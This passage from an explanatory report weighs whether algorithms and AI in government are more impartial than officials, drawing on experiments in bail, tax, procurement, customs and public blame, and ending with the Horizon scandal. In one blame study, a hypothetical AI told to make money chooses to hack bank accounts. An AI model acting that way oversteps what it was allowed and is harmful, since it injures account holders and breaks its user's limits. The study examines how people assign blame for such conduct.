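Kazakhstan went further in October 2025, when its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which owns many of the country's largest companies, announced that a system called SKAI would sit on its board as an independent voting member. If eight human directors split four to four over an investment, SKAI would cast the deciding vote. If it voted in favour and the investment failed, the government could dismiss the four directors who had also voted in favour, but it could only switch off or retrain SKAI. A human director would have to defend the deciding vote, but the people who chose SKAI's training data may have determined it without attending the meeting.

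AI candidates have so far been people who promised to follow a computer program. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve", with a chatbot that talked to voters and collected their views. He received 179 votes. If elected, he would have taken the seat and voted in parliament himself. In Denmark, an artists' collective founded the Synthetic Party in 2022 with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead, but the party did not collect enough signatures to stand in that year's election.

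Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a person could be a candidate, and the ballot carried Miller's name. VIC used a model from OpenAI, which cut off access because its rules prohibited political campaigning. Miller lost in the primary. If he had won, OpenAI could have shut off the chatbot at any time, before voters had a chance to remove Miller at the next election.

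## When is a machine more impartial than an official?

A machine can be more impartial than an official when the official's favouritism, prejudice or ignorance is the main problem and nobody with an interest in the result controls the rules or the data. Software has no relatives to help, which was the most convincing part of the Albanian prime minister's case for Diella. Studies of courts, tax offices and public contracts give that argument a good deal of support. But in some of them, people who could no longer influence the decision instead influenced something it depended on.

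### The argument for rules

An official with discretion can favour a cousin, take a bribe, or treat two similar applicants differently because one came in at the end of a long day. A fixed rule removes those opportunities wherever it leaves the official nothing to decide. It also makes favouritism easier to spot. If the lowest bid must win but the second lowest does, anyone with the list of bids can see that something is wrong.

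Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination can be easier to detect in a predictive model than in a person, provided the law requires the model's builders to keep records. When someone accuses an employer of discrimination, a court has to work out why the employer made the decision. The employer may lie, or may not know, because people often find reasons for a decision after making it. A model's builders choose what it predicts, which past cases it learns from and which facts it uses. If they record those choices, an investigator can examine each one, and can also run the model twice on the same applicant with a single fact changed. Without such records, a model may be harder to examine than a person.

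Researchers can run the same kind of test on people, but they need an experiment to do it. In Dakar, Senegal, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, showed tax officials photographs of properties and asked what each was worth. Officials valued the same property 31% lower when the description said the owner was retired. They associated retirement with hardship, although retired owners in the city were no poorer than others. One of the formulas that could replace these officials used only a property's location and built area, so it could not make this mistake.

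### Predicting who will return to court

The best-known comparison of a model with officials concerns bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) uses records of about 750,000 New York City defendants to test whether a model could predict that risk better than judges.

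Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, so the researchers used differences between judges, who saw broadly similar defendants but released different shares of them. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 80. The researchers take the lenient judges' 90 and remove the ten the model scores as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. The remaining 80 were all released, so court records show how many failed to return. The researchers can then compare that number with the failures among the stricter judges' 80.

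Their main estimates also used outcomes for people whom judges had released to infer likely outcomes for similar defendants who were jailed. By those estimates, the model could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures to appear. Either way, it could also have narrowed racial disparities in who went to jail. In later work, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

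These results come from simulations, and real judges can ignore a model or use it for their own reasons. Albright (2024) studied bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright thinks this happened because judges could point to the recommendation if someone they released was later arrested for violence. If so, the decisions changed partly because leniency had become less risky for judges' reputations, and not only because judges had better information about defendants.

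### Two tax experiments in Senegal

Knebelmann and colleagues studied the Senegalese tax administration's first digital property tax census in Dakar, which covered about 41,600 properties in 94 neighbourhoods between 2021 and 2023. In a randomly chosen half of the neighbourhoods, officials valued each property by their own judgement, as they always had. In the other half, a formula valued properties using satellite images and features that officials recorded on site. The researchers also tried a formula that used only the remotely collected data. Certified assessors valued 2,289 of the properties as a benchmark.

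The formula that used officials' notes reduced the average error by 45%. The remote formula reduced it by 56%, doing better because officials had entered some of the features wrongly. Officials had undervalued expensive properties so badly that owners of the most valuable fifth of properties would have paid 1.7% of a year's rental value in tax, while owners of the cheapest fifth would have paid 3.8%. Under the tax code, owners of the most valuable fifth should have paid 8.6%, and the remote formula raised their rate to 6.6%.

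Officials in Dakar undervalued expensive houses mostly because they didn't know what the houses were worth. The evidence points away from bribery, since they undervalued these houses just as much when they worked from photographs and had nothing to gain, and whether or not they had met the owner. The formula's advantage therefore came more from better information and consistency than from its lack of personal interest. Officials were less likely than the formula to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties, and the researchers suggest leaving those valuations to officials if the government wants to avoid overcharging poorer owners.

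An experiment on company audits in the same tax administration had the opposite result. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, report that inspectors selected half of a year's audits, while the other half were selected using a risk score that was transparent to its users. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits selected using the score. Those audits also found 47% less evasion, and corruption did not fall.

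The designers of the property formula had 4,916 professional valuations to calibrate it with, but the designers of the risk score had no equivalent because nobody could observe tax evasion in advance. Skilled inspectors also knew things about firms that were not in the data. The score may well have been impartial in the sense of applying the same rule to every firm, but a lottery would have been impartial in that sense too.

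### Discretion over public contracts

Public procurement is where governments most often promise that technology will stop corruption. Before India put its rural road tenders online, officials in the state of Uttar Pradesh had to check bidders' technical qualifications and award each contract to the lowest qualified bidder. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) examined 188 of these contracts. In 155 there was only one bidder. In 24 of the other 33, officials disqualified every bidder but one, and in the remaining nine they disqualified no one. The lowest-bid rule was impartial, but in 95% of cases officials had no second price to compare.

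Several Indian states adopted online systems that let any authorised contractor see a tender and bid from anywhere. Until the technical check was over, officials could not see bidders' names or see or change their prices. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues compared changes in Indian states and Indonesian provinces that adopted such systems with changes in those that had not yet done so. In India the quality grades of roads rose by about 12%, and in Indonesia the share of construction projects finished on time rose from 5% to 20%. Prices did not clearly fall in either country. Better contractors from outside the region won more often, so the gain seems to have come largely from letting in firms that local officials or competitors had kept out.

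Studies of officials who gained more discretion support the same conclusion. In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2024) found that Hungarian buyers manipulated contract values to stay below the limit for avoiding an auction, and that the extra discretion raised prices and led them to choose less productive firms. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, found contracts bunched around similar limits in the Czech Republic. After an Italian reform widened officials' discretion over municipal works, politically connected firms won a larger share, according to Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues (2021) in *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement*.

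Discretion does not always lead to corruption, though. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) matched more than 200,000 Italian construction auctions with a confidential police list of people under investigation for corruption. Firms linked to people on the list were no more likely to win when officials negotiated with invited firms than in open auctions, as long as officials invited as many firms as the law required. When officials invited too few, these firms' chance of winning rose by 1.9 percentage points, or 11%. Loosening the rules in Italy cut delays by 14% and hardly changed how often suspect firms won.

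That doesn't contradict the finding about connected firms, because a firm can have friends in politics without anyone suspecting it of a crime. Being under investigation also doesn't prove guilt. But the result suggests that competition between firms limits corruption at least as much as taking choices away from officials does, and an AI minister that scored bids from a single firm would provide no competition.

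### Records and goals

A model learns from records that people made. Court records of who failed to appear are fairly reliable, because the court itself notes who is missing. Arrest records depend partly on where police look, so a model trained to predict arrests can give a higher score to someone who lives in a heavily policed district. The Dutch benefits office had a similar problem when it used its officials' harsh decisions to train its risk model.

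A model can also predict the wrong thing accurately. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted treatment cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that choosing patients fairly would have raised the Black share of those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

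This case warns against models but also supports the argument for them. The researchers could find the bias, measure it and trace it to one choice because they had the scores, the records and the goal the designers had set. They could hardly have done the same with thousands of doctors each making their own referrals.

### When favouritism moves elsewhere

Customs offices around the world use a computer to assign import declarations to inspectors at random, so that an importer's agent can't choose a friendly inspector. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the assignment was really random in Madagascar's main port, which had about 16 inspectors. If the inspectors had equal workloads, an agent with 160 declarations should have been assigned each of them about ten times. If an agent got the same inspector 50 times, someone had probably helped the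 agent get around the random assignment.

Inspectors handled 10% of declarations in breach of the random assignment. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. The researchers estimate that each would have brought in 26% more tax without the scheme. They observed no bribes, but the pattern fits agents paying the customs computer staff or the port manager to send their papers to a chosen inspector.

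The management suspended the head of the computer department and gave the random assignment to an outside organisation. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared. A few months later, computer staff found that they could briefly switch off the trigger that sent declarations to the outside organisation. Its software was still impartial with the declarations it received, but 7.2% of declarations never reached it.

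Ordinary performance figures would not have exposed the corrupt inspectors. The most corrupt collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because they had arranged to receive the most valuable declarations. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* points out that this made them harder to catch. Researchers could identify them because the random rule showed what an honest pattern would look like.

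A requirement that only one bidder meets can decide a tender before any software runs, as in the example of the ministry buying software. Scoring criteria can do the same without formally excluding anyone. Suppose a city wants a firm to maintain its street lights. The firm that has done the work for ten years offers €5 million. A rival with 12 years' experience in other cities offers €4 million. Both promise to repair a broken light within 24 hours. The cheapest bid gets 40 points for price and a more expensive one gets proportionally fewer, so the current firm gets 32. The official who drafts the tender wants the current firm to win and writes the criteria in the upper part of the table. An official with no favourite might have written those in the lower part.

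| | Current firm | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Criteria written for the current firm** | | |
| Price (up to 40) | 32 | 40 |
| Years maintaining this city's lights (3 points each, up to 30) | 30 | 0 |
| Depot within 5 km of the city centre (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 92 | 40 |
| **Criteria written without a favourite** | | |
| Price (up to 40) | 32 | 40 |
| Years maintaining any city's lights (3 points each, up to 30) | 30 | 30 |
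| Guaranteed repair within 24 hours (30) | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 92 | 100 |

Under the first criteria, the current firm has 60 points before anyone looks at the prices, and the rival can't get more than 40. The program adds up the points correctly. Swapping the firms' names would not change the scores, so the usual test for bias would find nothing. The city pays €1 million more than it had to, and the official can truthfully say that a computer chose the winner.

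Each criterion has an innocent justification, since a firm that knows the wiring and works nearby may well do a better job. This kind of rigging is therefore hard to prove from one tender, but it can be detected across many. Decarolis and colleagues found that Italian auctions with criteria other than price were 1 percentage point, or 6%, more likely to go to a firm under investigation than auctions decided on price alone. Officials who were under suspicion were also more likely to use the kinds of auction that are easiest to abuse. Banning such criteria would have a drawback, because the auctions that used them had smaller cost overruns.

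### Earning the claim

An official can fairly call a system impartial if people outside the agency have had a real chance to prove otherwise, and if the claim covers only the steps they could check. For the street-light tender as a whole, outsiders would need to be able to check the drafting as well as the scoring.

The agency has to publish its rules early enough for people to object. If the city publishes the criteria before bids are due, the rival can ask why a depot 9 km away is worth nothing. Agencies often reply that people will game a published formula. That worry is reasonable for a fraud score but much less so for the remote formula in Dakar, because an owner cannot easily change a building's location or size.

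To establish that a machine is more impartial than an official, somebody independent has to test it against a benchmark that the agency did not produce, and against the officials it would replace. Dakar's assessors provided such a benchmark, but it was imperfect because only one assessor valued each property and nobody could check the assessors for bias. Without the audit experiment in Senegal, the government could have gone on thinking that the score was an improvement. The test also has to cover the exceptions and be repeated, because Madagascar's reform worked for only a few months before staff found a way around it.

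Named people have to be responsible for the criteria, the data and decisions to make exceptions. In the tender, one official should have to sign for the 30 points that the depot earns. In a customs office, the system should record who switched off the trigger and when.

Finally, an appeal has to be able to change the criteria. If the rival can only ask the city to check the arithmetic, it will get 40 points again. A successful appeal should also lead the agency to correct other cases decided the same way. The Australian government did not do this when tribunal members rejected robodebts. And firms must be able to appeal without facing threats like those prosecutors allege in Albania.

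## Do people blame officials less, or trust them more, when an algorithm decides?

People rarely blame officials much less when an algorithm is involved. In the largest experiments, they held a judge or a public body about as responsible for a bad outcome whether or not an algorithm had played a part. The exceptions are a small laboratory game and a set of studies on discrimination in hiring. The results on trust are more mixed. Many people would rather have an algorithm decide than a person, especially a person from the other political party, but they also feel they have less control over a government that uses one.

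Most of this evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign each participant one of several versions of a short story and compare the answers. If the versions differ only in whether a judge consulted an algorithm, any difference in blame comes from either the algorithm or chance.

### Paying for a machine's mistake

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's ticket prices rose sharply, and the company blamed its automated booking system. The president of Germany's cartel office, Andreas Mundt, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". An early version of the paper *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) tells this story and notes that the excuse did little to calm the public.

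*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people can avoid blame by delegating to an algorithm, using a game with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten picture puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. In one group the delegate was another participant, and in the other it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer then picked one of the ten answers at random. If it was right, a third person received a bonus, so a bad choice could cost that person money.

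The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to 40 units (€4). They chose an amount for each possible case before learning which had happened. On average they added money in every case, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward.

| Average change in the decider's pay, in units | Group with a human delegate | Group with a machine delegate |
| --- | --- | --- |
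| Used own answers and failed | 7.29 | 8.53 |
| Delegated, and the delegate failed | 8.26 | 12.96 |
| Used own answers and succeeded | 20.28 | 23.78 |
| Delegated, and the delegate succeeded | 20.94 | 27.00 |

Feier and colleagues conclude that people may avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. When a machine failed, the person who had chosen it got 4.43 units more than someone in the same group who had failed alone. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. With a human delegate, the gap was less than one unit.

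The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The study compared delegators with non-delegators inside each group, but did not report a direct test of machine delegates against human ones. A rough test using the published averages and spreads puts the gap between 12.96 and 8.26 at about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one experiment in five. People also paid somewhat more for delegating to a machine that succeeded, so some of them may have approved of using it. The whole benefit of having a machine to blame was only 44 cents.

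### A judge who follows the computer

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, gave Americans a case in which a judge grants probation to a defendant who has repeatedly driven drunk, and the defendant then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both advise the judge, who either follows their recommendation of probation or overrules their recommendation of prison.

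Critics of algorithms that advise judges fear that judges will escape blame when they follow the algorithm and get more blame when they overrule it. Ozer and colleagues predicted the same. They registered their predictions before analysing the data, so they could not later choose ones that fitted the results.

In the first study, with 2,765 people, a judge who followed the algorithm got more blame than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale (about 0.8 of a point on a scale from 1 to 10). Overruling the algorithm raised blame by 6%. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from a computer. When the algorithm had recommended probation, participants blamed it too, but they did not blame the judge any less. All these effects were small, and they did not change how likely people were to vote for the judge.

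A second study of 1,423 people found differences in the same direction, but they were small enough to be due to chance. Participants who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on their own judgement, and those who thought so blamed the judge more, which may explain why following advice might add to the blame. One participant wrote, "They hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief accounted for about two-thirds of the effect, but warn that the estimate is not very robust.

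When the judge overruled the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge 33% more than those who trusted them least. Most participants did not trust experts enough to blame the judge any more for overruling the algorithm.

Ozer and colleagues analysed only people who had passed attention checks, 62% of one sample and 40% of another. This weakness could favour the judge's critics, because many voters learn about a case from a headline, and an inattentive reader might be quicker to accept that the computer had recommended the decision. The judge in the story also made the final decision, whereas many robodebts had no equivalent of the judge for the public to blame.

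### Discrimination without a prejudiced person

When an employer unfairly rejects older or Black applicants, people want to know who made the decision and whether it was prejudiced. Using an algorithm seems to protect the employer most on the second question. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* describes six studies of sexism, ageism and racism in hiring, including one sample of tech workers. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because they were less likely to think prejudice had motivated it. They were also more likely to endorse racial stereotypes after algorithmic discrimination, perhaps because a machine's decision looks more like a fact about the group.

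The later journal version, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, reports that people were less likely to find a company legally liable if it had discriminated through an algorithm.

Participants assumed, unprompted, that a machine has no prejudice, which is part of the claim that machines are neutral. They were right if prejudice means hostile feelings. It is also reasonable to be angrier with a manager who dislikes Black people than with one who bought bad software. But the second manager may have been negligent, and a machine's lack of feelings is not evidence that anyone tested it before using it on applicants.

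Public bodies do not seem to get the same protection. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff.

The two findings are compatible, because a person can be less angry with an organisation and still hold it responsible. People may also expect more of a government, which they cannot leave, than of an employer. Many of the Dutch participants had probably heard of the childcare benefits scandal.

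The Dutch participants did hold the public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. Christopher Hood describes handing work to others as one strategy for avoiding blame, and on this evidence an agency avoids more blame by outsourcing an algorithm than by using one. Outsourcing is a poor excuse, though, since the agency chose the supplier and could have set conditions.

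Explaining the system may not change much either. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that making an AI system explainable did not change how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. Concerns about fairness and harm led people to blame designers and users more but hardly affected how much they blamed the AI. Their reactions to the AI depended on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense.

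### Sharing the blame or moving it

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers ask about blame. If participants rate each party separately, they can blame the algorithm without blaming the judge any less. But if they have to divide a fixed amount of blame, assigning more to the algorithm leaves less for everyone else.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) examines how mock jurors divide fault with and without the option of assigning some of it to an AI system. Suppose jurors give a chatbot 40% of the fault for an injury, its owner 40% and the injured customer 20%. A chatbot can't pay damages, so its 40% has to go to someone else. If the jurors split it in proportion to the other shares, the owner ends up with 67% and the customer with 33%. If they move all of it to the customer, the customer has 60%, and in many American states a person with more than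 half of the fault gets no compensation. A minister who says that "the system" was at fault raises the same problem, because someone still has to answer for the system's share.

Blame also depends on what the machine did. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, and the system chose to do so by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI at 78 for blame and the user at 45. No version of the story had a human assistant in place of the AI, so the result doesn't show whether people blamed the user less because the assistant was a machine.

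Few government systems resemble that AI. In robodebt, officials chose income averaging. People who imagine an independent agent will misjudge such a case, and phrases such as Boris Johnson's "mutant algorithm" encourage them to imagine one.

Other comparisons have produced mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* reports an experiment based on publicised AI failures, in which people judged the AI's part more wrong when the failure involved a moral violation, but not the part played by the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In studies of cars, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less than the human one when both had made a mistake, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested. People are probably not consistently lenient or harsh towards machines, and even a consistent pattern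 would not show how they treat the people in charge.

### Whether decision-makers expect protection

An official might use a machine to deflect blame even if this doesn't work. Albright's study of bail suggested that judges follow lenient recommendations partly because they expect the recommendations to protect them from blame. The experiments by Ozer and colleagues suggest that the public would still blame them. But judges may worry more about journalists or senior colleagues than about the average voter, and no participants in those experiments answered in either role.

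Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, tested this motive with 143 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each played the head of a business making walking frames and received an adviser's sales forecast for the coming year, which they could adjust. The researchers deliberately made this forecast a bad one. A manager whose final figure was too far out would have to justify it in writing to the board, which would question their competence. Some managers learned that they would not have to write anything if they left the forecast unchanged. These managers could earn slightly more by correcting the forecast or protect themselves by accepting it.

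When a human marketing expert advised them, managers changed the forecast by 5.1% on average if they would have to justify a large error either way, but by only 2.8% if accepting the forecast excused them from doing so. With an AI adviser, the figures were 5.2% and 6.0%. The managers relied on the human adviser to avoid blame, but didn't rely on the AI in this way. Aschauer and colleagues had expected this, because managers can't be sure that a superior will let them blame an algorithm.

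The groups were small, with only 23 managers in the one that could hide behind a human expert, and the difference between human and AI advisers fell just short of statistical significance. One result hints at an exception: managers who found the AI socially competent, meaning that they felt comfortable interacting with it, changed its forecast by 4.5%, compared with 6.9% for those who didn't. Other research points more clearly towards people using machines as cover. Aschauer and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Stout and colleagues in which people who expected to have to justify their travel arrangements preferred to leave the choice to software.

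In the puzzle game, 56% of participants delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best predictor of delegating was how many mistakes participants thought they had made. Most seem to have been trying to get the third person a bonus, and they didn't expect leniency.

Feier and colleagues gave their algorithm no name, voice or face, because people may find it easier to blame a more human-like agent. If so, a character like Diella, to which Albania's government gave all three, could make a better scapegoat than an ordinary computer program. The researchers' game could not test this.

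### Preferring a machine to the other party

The case for an AI minister rests on the idea that people distrust the humans who would otherwise decide. *Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) tested a political version of this idea in the summer of 2024 by asking about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set interest rates in place of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump, a Republican, had appointed the Fed's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link Powell to either party.

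People were more willing to hand the decision to AI after reading that a president of the other party, rather than their own, had appointed Powell. Among people whose view of Powell changed because of this information, DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that support for AI rose by more than 45%. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports the same tendency when people look for information: a representative sample of 1,054 American adults preferred AI to human sources on political conflicts.

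A claim that a machine favours no party should therefore appeal most to people who dislike the party in power. In Albania, though, the opposition protested against Diella. The leader of the rival party had chosen Diella and remained responsible for it, whereas nobody had appointed the AI in the interest-rate experiment. People who want a machine because they distrust the government have little reason to welcome one that the government controls.

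People may prefer an algorithm even when they have no political opponent to avoid. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports an online experiment with 212 people, nearly all students. Participants earned tokens through luck, effort and talent. In pairs, they then chose whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute their combined earnings. The person had nothing to gain and had been asked only to be fair. The algorithm followed the answers of 506 people in an earlier survey about what was fair. For example, when only one player had earned tokens through effort, 76% of them let that player keep the tokens, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%.

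Participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. To test whether they were trying to avoid bias, the researchers told some of them which of two paintings each person in the group preferred, including the human decider. Even a shared preference this trivial can make people favour their own side. If fear of favouritism had been the reason, more people should have chosen the algorithm in this version, but the share barely changed, from 63.3% to 63.9%.

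Chugunova and Luhan conclude that participants did not prefer the algorithm out of concern about bias. That holds for their experiment, but a shared taste in paintings gives much less reason to suspect bias than an official's cousin bidding for a public contract. Participants who thought it was easy for humans to be unbiased were also somewhat more likely to choose the person.

Participants' choice of decider did not quite match their satisfaction afterwards. They were slightly happier with decisions made by a person, whatever the result. They reacted worst to decisions that followed no consistent idea of fairness. These made up 13% of the algorithm's decisions, compared with 3% of the human deciders', because the algorithm drew separately for each kind of token. Public support for an algorithm at its launch is therefore poor evidence that people will accept its decisions.

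### More trust, less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, measured trust in the government as a whole. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK who read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail risk assessment. For each subject, participants read either how people do the work now or a description of how AI could do it that emphasised the advantages. Some versions added a paragraph describing a drawback.

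The description of AI and its benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also increased people's feeling that they were losing control over important government decisions by 0.36 of a point. A person can expect a government to make quick, good decisions and still feel unable to influence them. Accountability in Bovens's sense depends more on this feeling of control than on trust.

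The added paragraphs had a much larger effect. One warned that the state could become dependent on AI, another that people might not be able to challenge AI decisions, and a third that AI's workings were hard to understand. Participants who read any of these paragraphs rated their sense of losing control at about 5.4, compared with 4.14 among those who read about human officials, and they also reported less trust than that group. Between 66% and 71% of them wanted the state to use less AI. In a smaller earlier trial, people who read the paragraph about challenging decisions were less confident that they could effectively contest unfair treatment by the state.

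Every version about AI mentioned its benefits, so the added paragraph alone determined whether the government gained or lost trust. A minister therefore has a reason to talk about efficiency and leave out appeals. Wuttke and colleagues expect this to work only for a while. They predict that early successes will lead governments to use more AI, that the public will then learn more about its drawbacks, and that trust will fall. Their experiment simulates this by telling people about these drawbacks now, but it can't show that real voters will pay attention to them or remember them.

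In the elections that followed the best-known scandals, Rutte won in the Netherlands, while Australian voters removed the government that had run robodebt. Neither result measures what the scandal did to trust, because people were also voting on many other issues, including the pandemic in the Dutch case.

### Words that researchers have not varied

These experiments compare a machine with a person, or AI that has a drawback with AI that doesn't. None compares an official who calls the machine neutral with one who doesn't, so the effect of that rhetoric remains largely untested. Wuttke and colleagues come closest because they changed the wording of a description, but the description was about practical benefits rather than impartiality. They also had no version that presented the AI without praise, so the study can't show how much of the rise in trust came from the praise. Ozer and colleagues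 told everyone who read about the algorithm that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed it. That sounds like an endorsement, but its effect is unknown because all of those readers saw it.

A simple, direct test could reuse the drunk driver case and change only what the judge tells reporters afterwards. In one version, the judge says the system treats every defendant alike and has no interest in the result. In another, the judge says the recommendation was only advice and the decision was the judge's own. Researchers would need about 600 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the smallest effect in Ozer and colleagues' first study.

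Even that test would miss the main way a neutrality claim could work. Participants in these experiments know that somebody made a choice, because they are told that a judge granted probation or that a player delegated a puzzle. Agency laundering works on people who don't know this, such as a claimant who hears only that a program selected her file. To reproduce her position, researchers would have to leave out the official who set the threshold, tell half of the participants that the minister says the program is impartial, and ask all of them whom they would want to question.

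## Does a claim of neutrality weaken scrutiny and delay the correction of errors?

A claim that a machine is reliable can weaken scrutiny, and prosecutors made such a claim to a jury in the British Post Office's Horizon case. Showing that these claims delay the correction of errors is much harder. In three cases described here, and in robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials took between about five weeks and fifteen years to stop after the first clear warning. The ministers who praised their system most openly were among the quickest to drop it.

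### How a complaint gets nowhere

A person who disputes a computer's figures can face several obstacles. The agency may not give its reasons, as many Dutch parents found, or the supplier may keep the method secret, as in Houston. Robodebt's victims had to disprove their debts with old payslips. The official who reads a complaint usually trusts the computer's figures over a stranger's account. If the person wins, the agency cancels only that debt and closes the case.

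An agency can miss a fault that affects many people when their complaints are spread across its offices. If a fault harms 500 people over five years and they complain to 50 different offices, each office hears from about two a year, who look like careless customers. Someone would have to compare files across offices to see the pattern, and an official who believes the program is accurate has no reason to do so.

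### Horizon

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have.

Suppose the screen showed £10,000 in cash and the sub-postmaster counted £8,000. She could pay in £2,000 of her own, accept the shortfall as a debt, or declare that the cash was there. The screen gave her no way to dispute the figure, and she had to settle the accounts before she could carry on trading. If she paid, the records showed a branch that balanced. If she declared cash she didn't have, she committed the crime of false accounting.

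Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to Law Gazette. The Post Office, which said it had lost the money, brought most of these prosecutions itself, so it also investigated the suspects and decided what evidence to hand over. There was about one conviction a week, in courts all over the country. Many sub-postmasters later said the helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble.

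Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno, Wales, reported unexplained shortfalls in 2000. He refused to pay, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Lee Castleton, in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about his losses. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and in 2007 a judge held that the accounts he had signed were binding unless he could show they were wrong. Castleton, who couldn't afford a lawyer, lost and had to pay costs of £321,000. A note by the Post Office's solicitor, which emerged many years later, recorded that the case was meant more to defend Horizon and warn other sub-postmasters than to recover the money.

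Seema Misra's trial in 2010 is a clear example of a claim about the software weakening scrutiny. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. Her lawyers blamed Horizon and asked for Fujitsu's records of faults. The prosecutor told the jury that the system was robust. Shortly before the trial, a Post Office lawyer had received a memo warning that a bug had made accounts wrong in dozens of branches and could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. The defence never saw the memo. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

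"Robust" is a claim about accuracy rather than impartiality, but it had the same effect as a claim of neutrality. If the software could not be at fault, the person at the counter had to be to blame for the missing money. Ministers also relied on the Post Office's assurances. In 2010 Ed Davey, the postal affairs minister, refused to meet Bates because he did not think a meeting would serve "any useful purpose". He changed his mind later that year.

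### The presumption that the computer is right

A change in English law helped the Post Office. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party who wanted to use a computer's output as evidence had to show that the computer was working properly or that any fault had not affected the output. Computer Weekly recounts that in 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, asked whether to replace this rule with a presumption that computers work. The objection to the rule was that prosecutions might fail for purely technical reasons, and Law Gazette reports that "The Post Office got its way." The Commission decided that section 69 served "no useful purpose", a phrase quoted in another Law Gazette report, and its repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

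Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence, sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have gone wrong, the prosecution must prove that it was working correctly. But she usually needs the supplier's fault records to show this, and a court might not order the supplier to hand them over until she can point to a fault.

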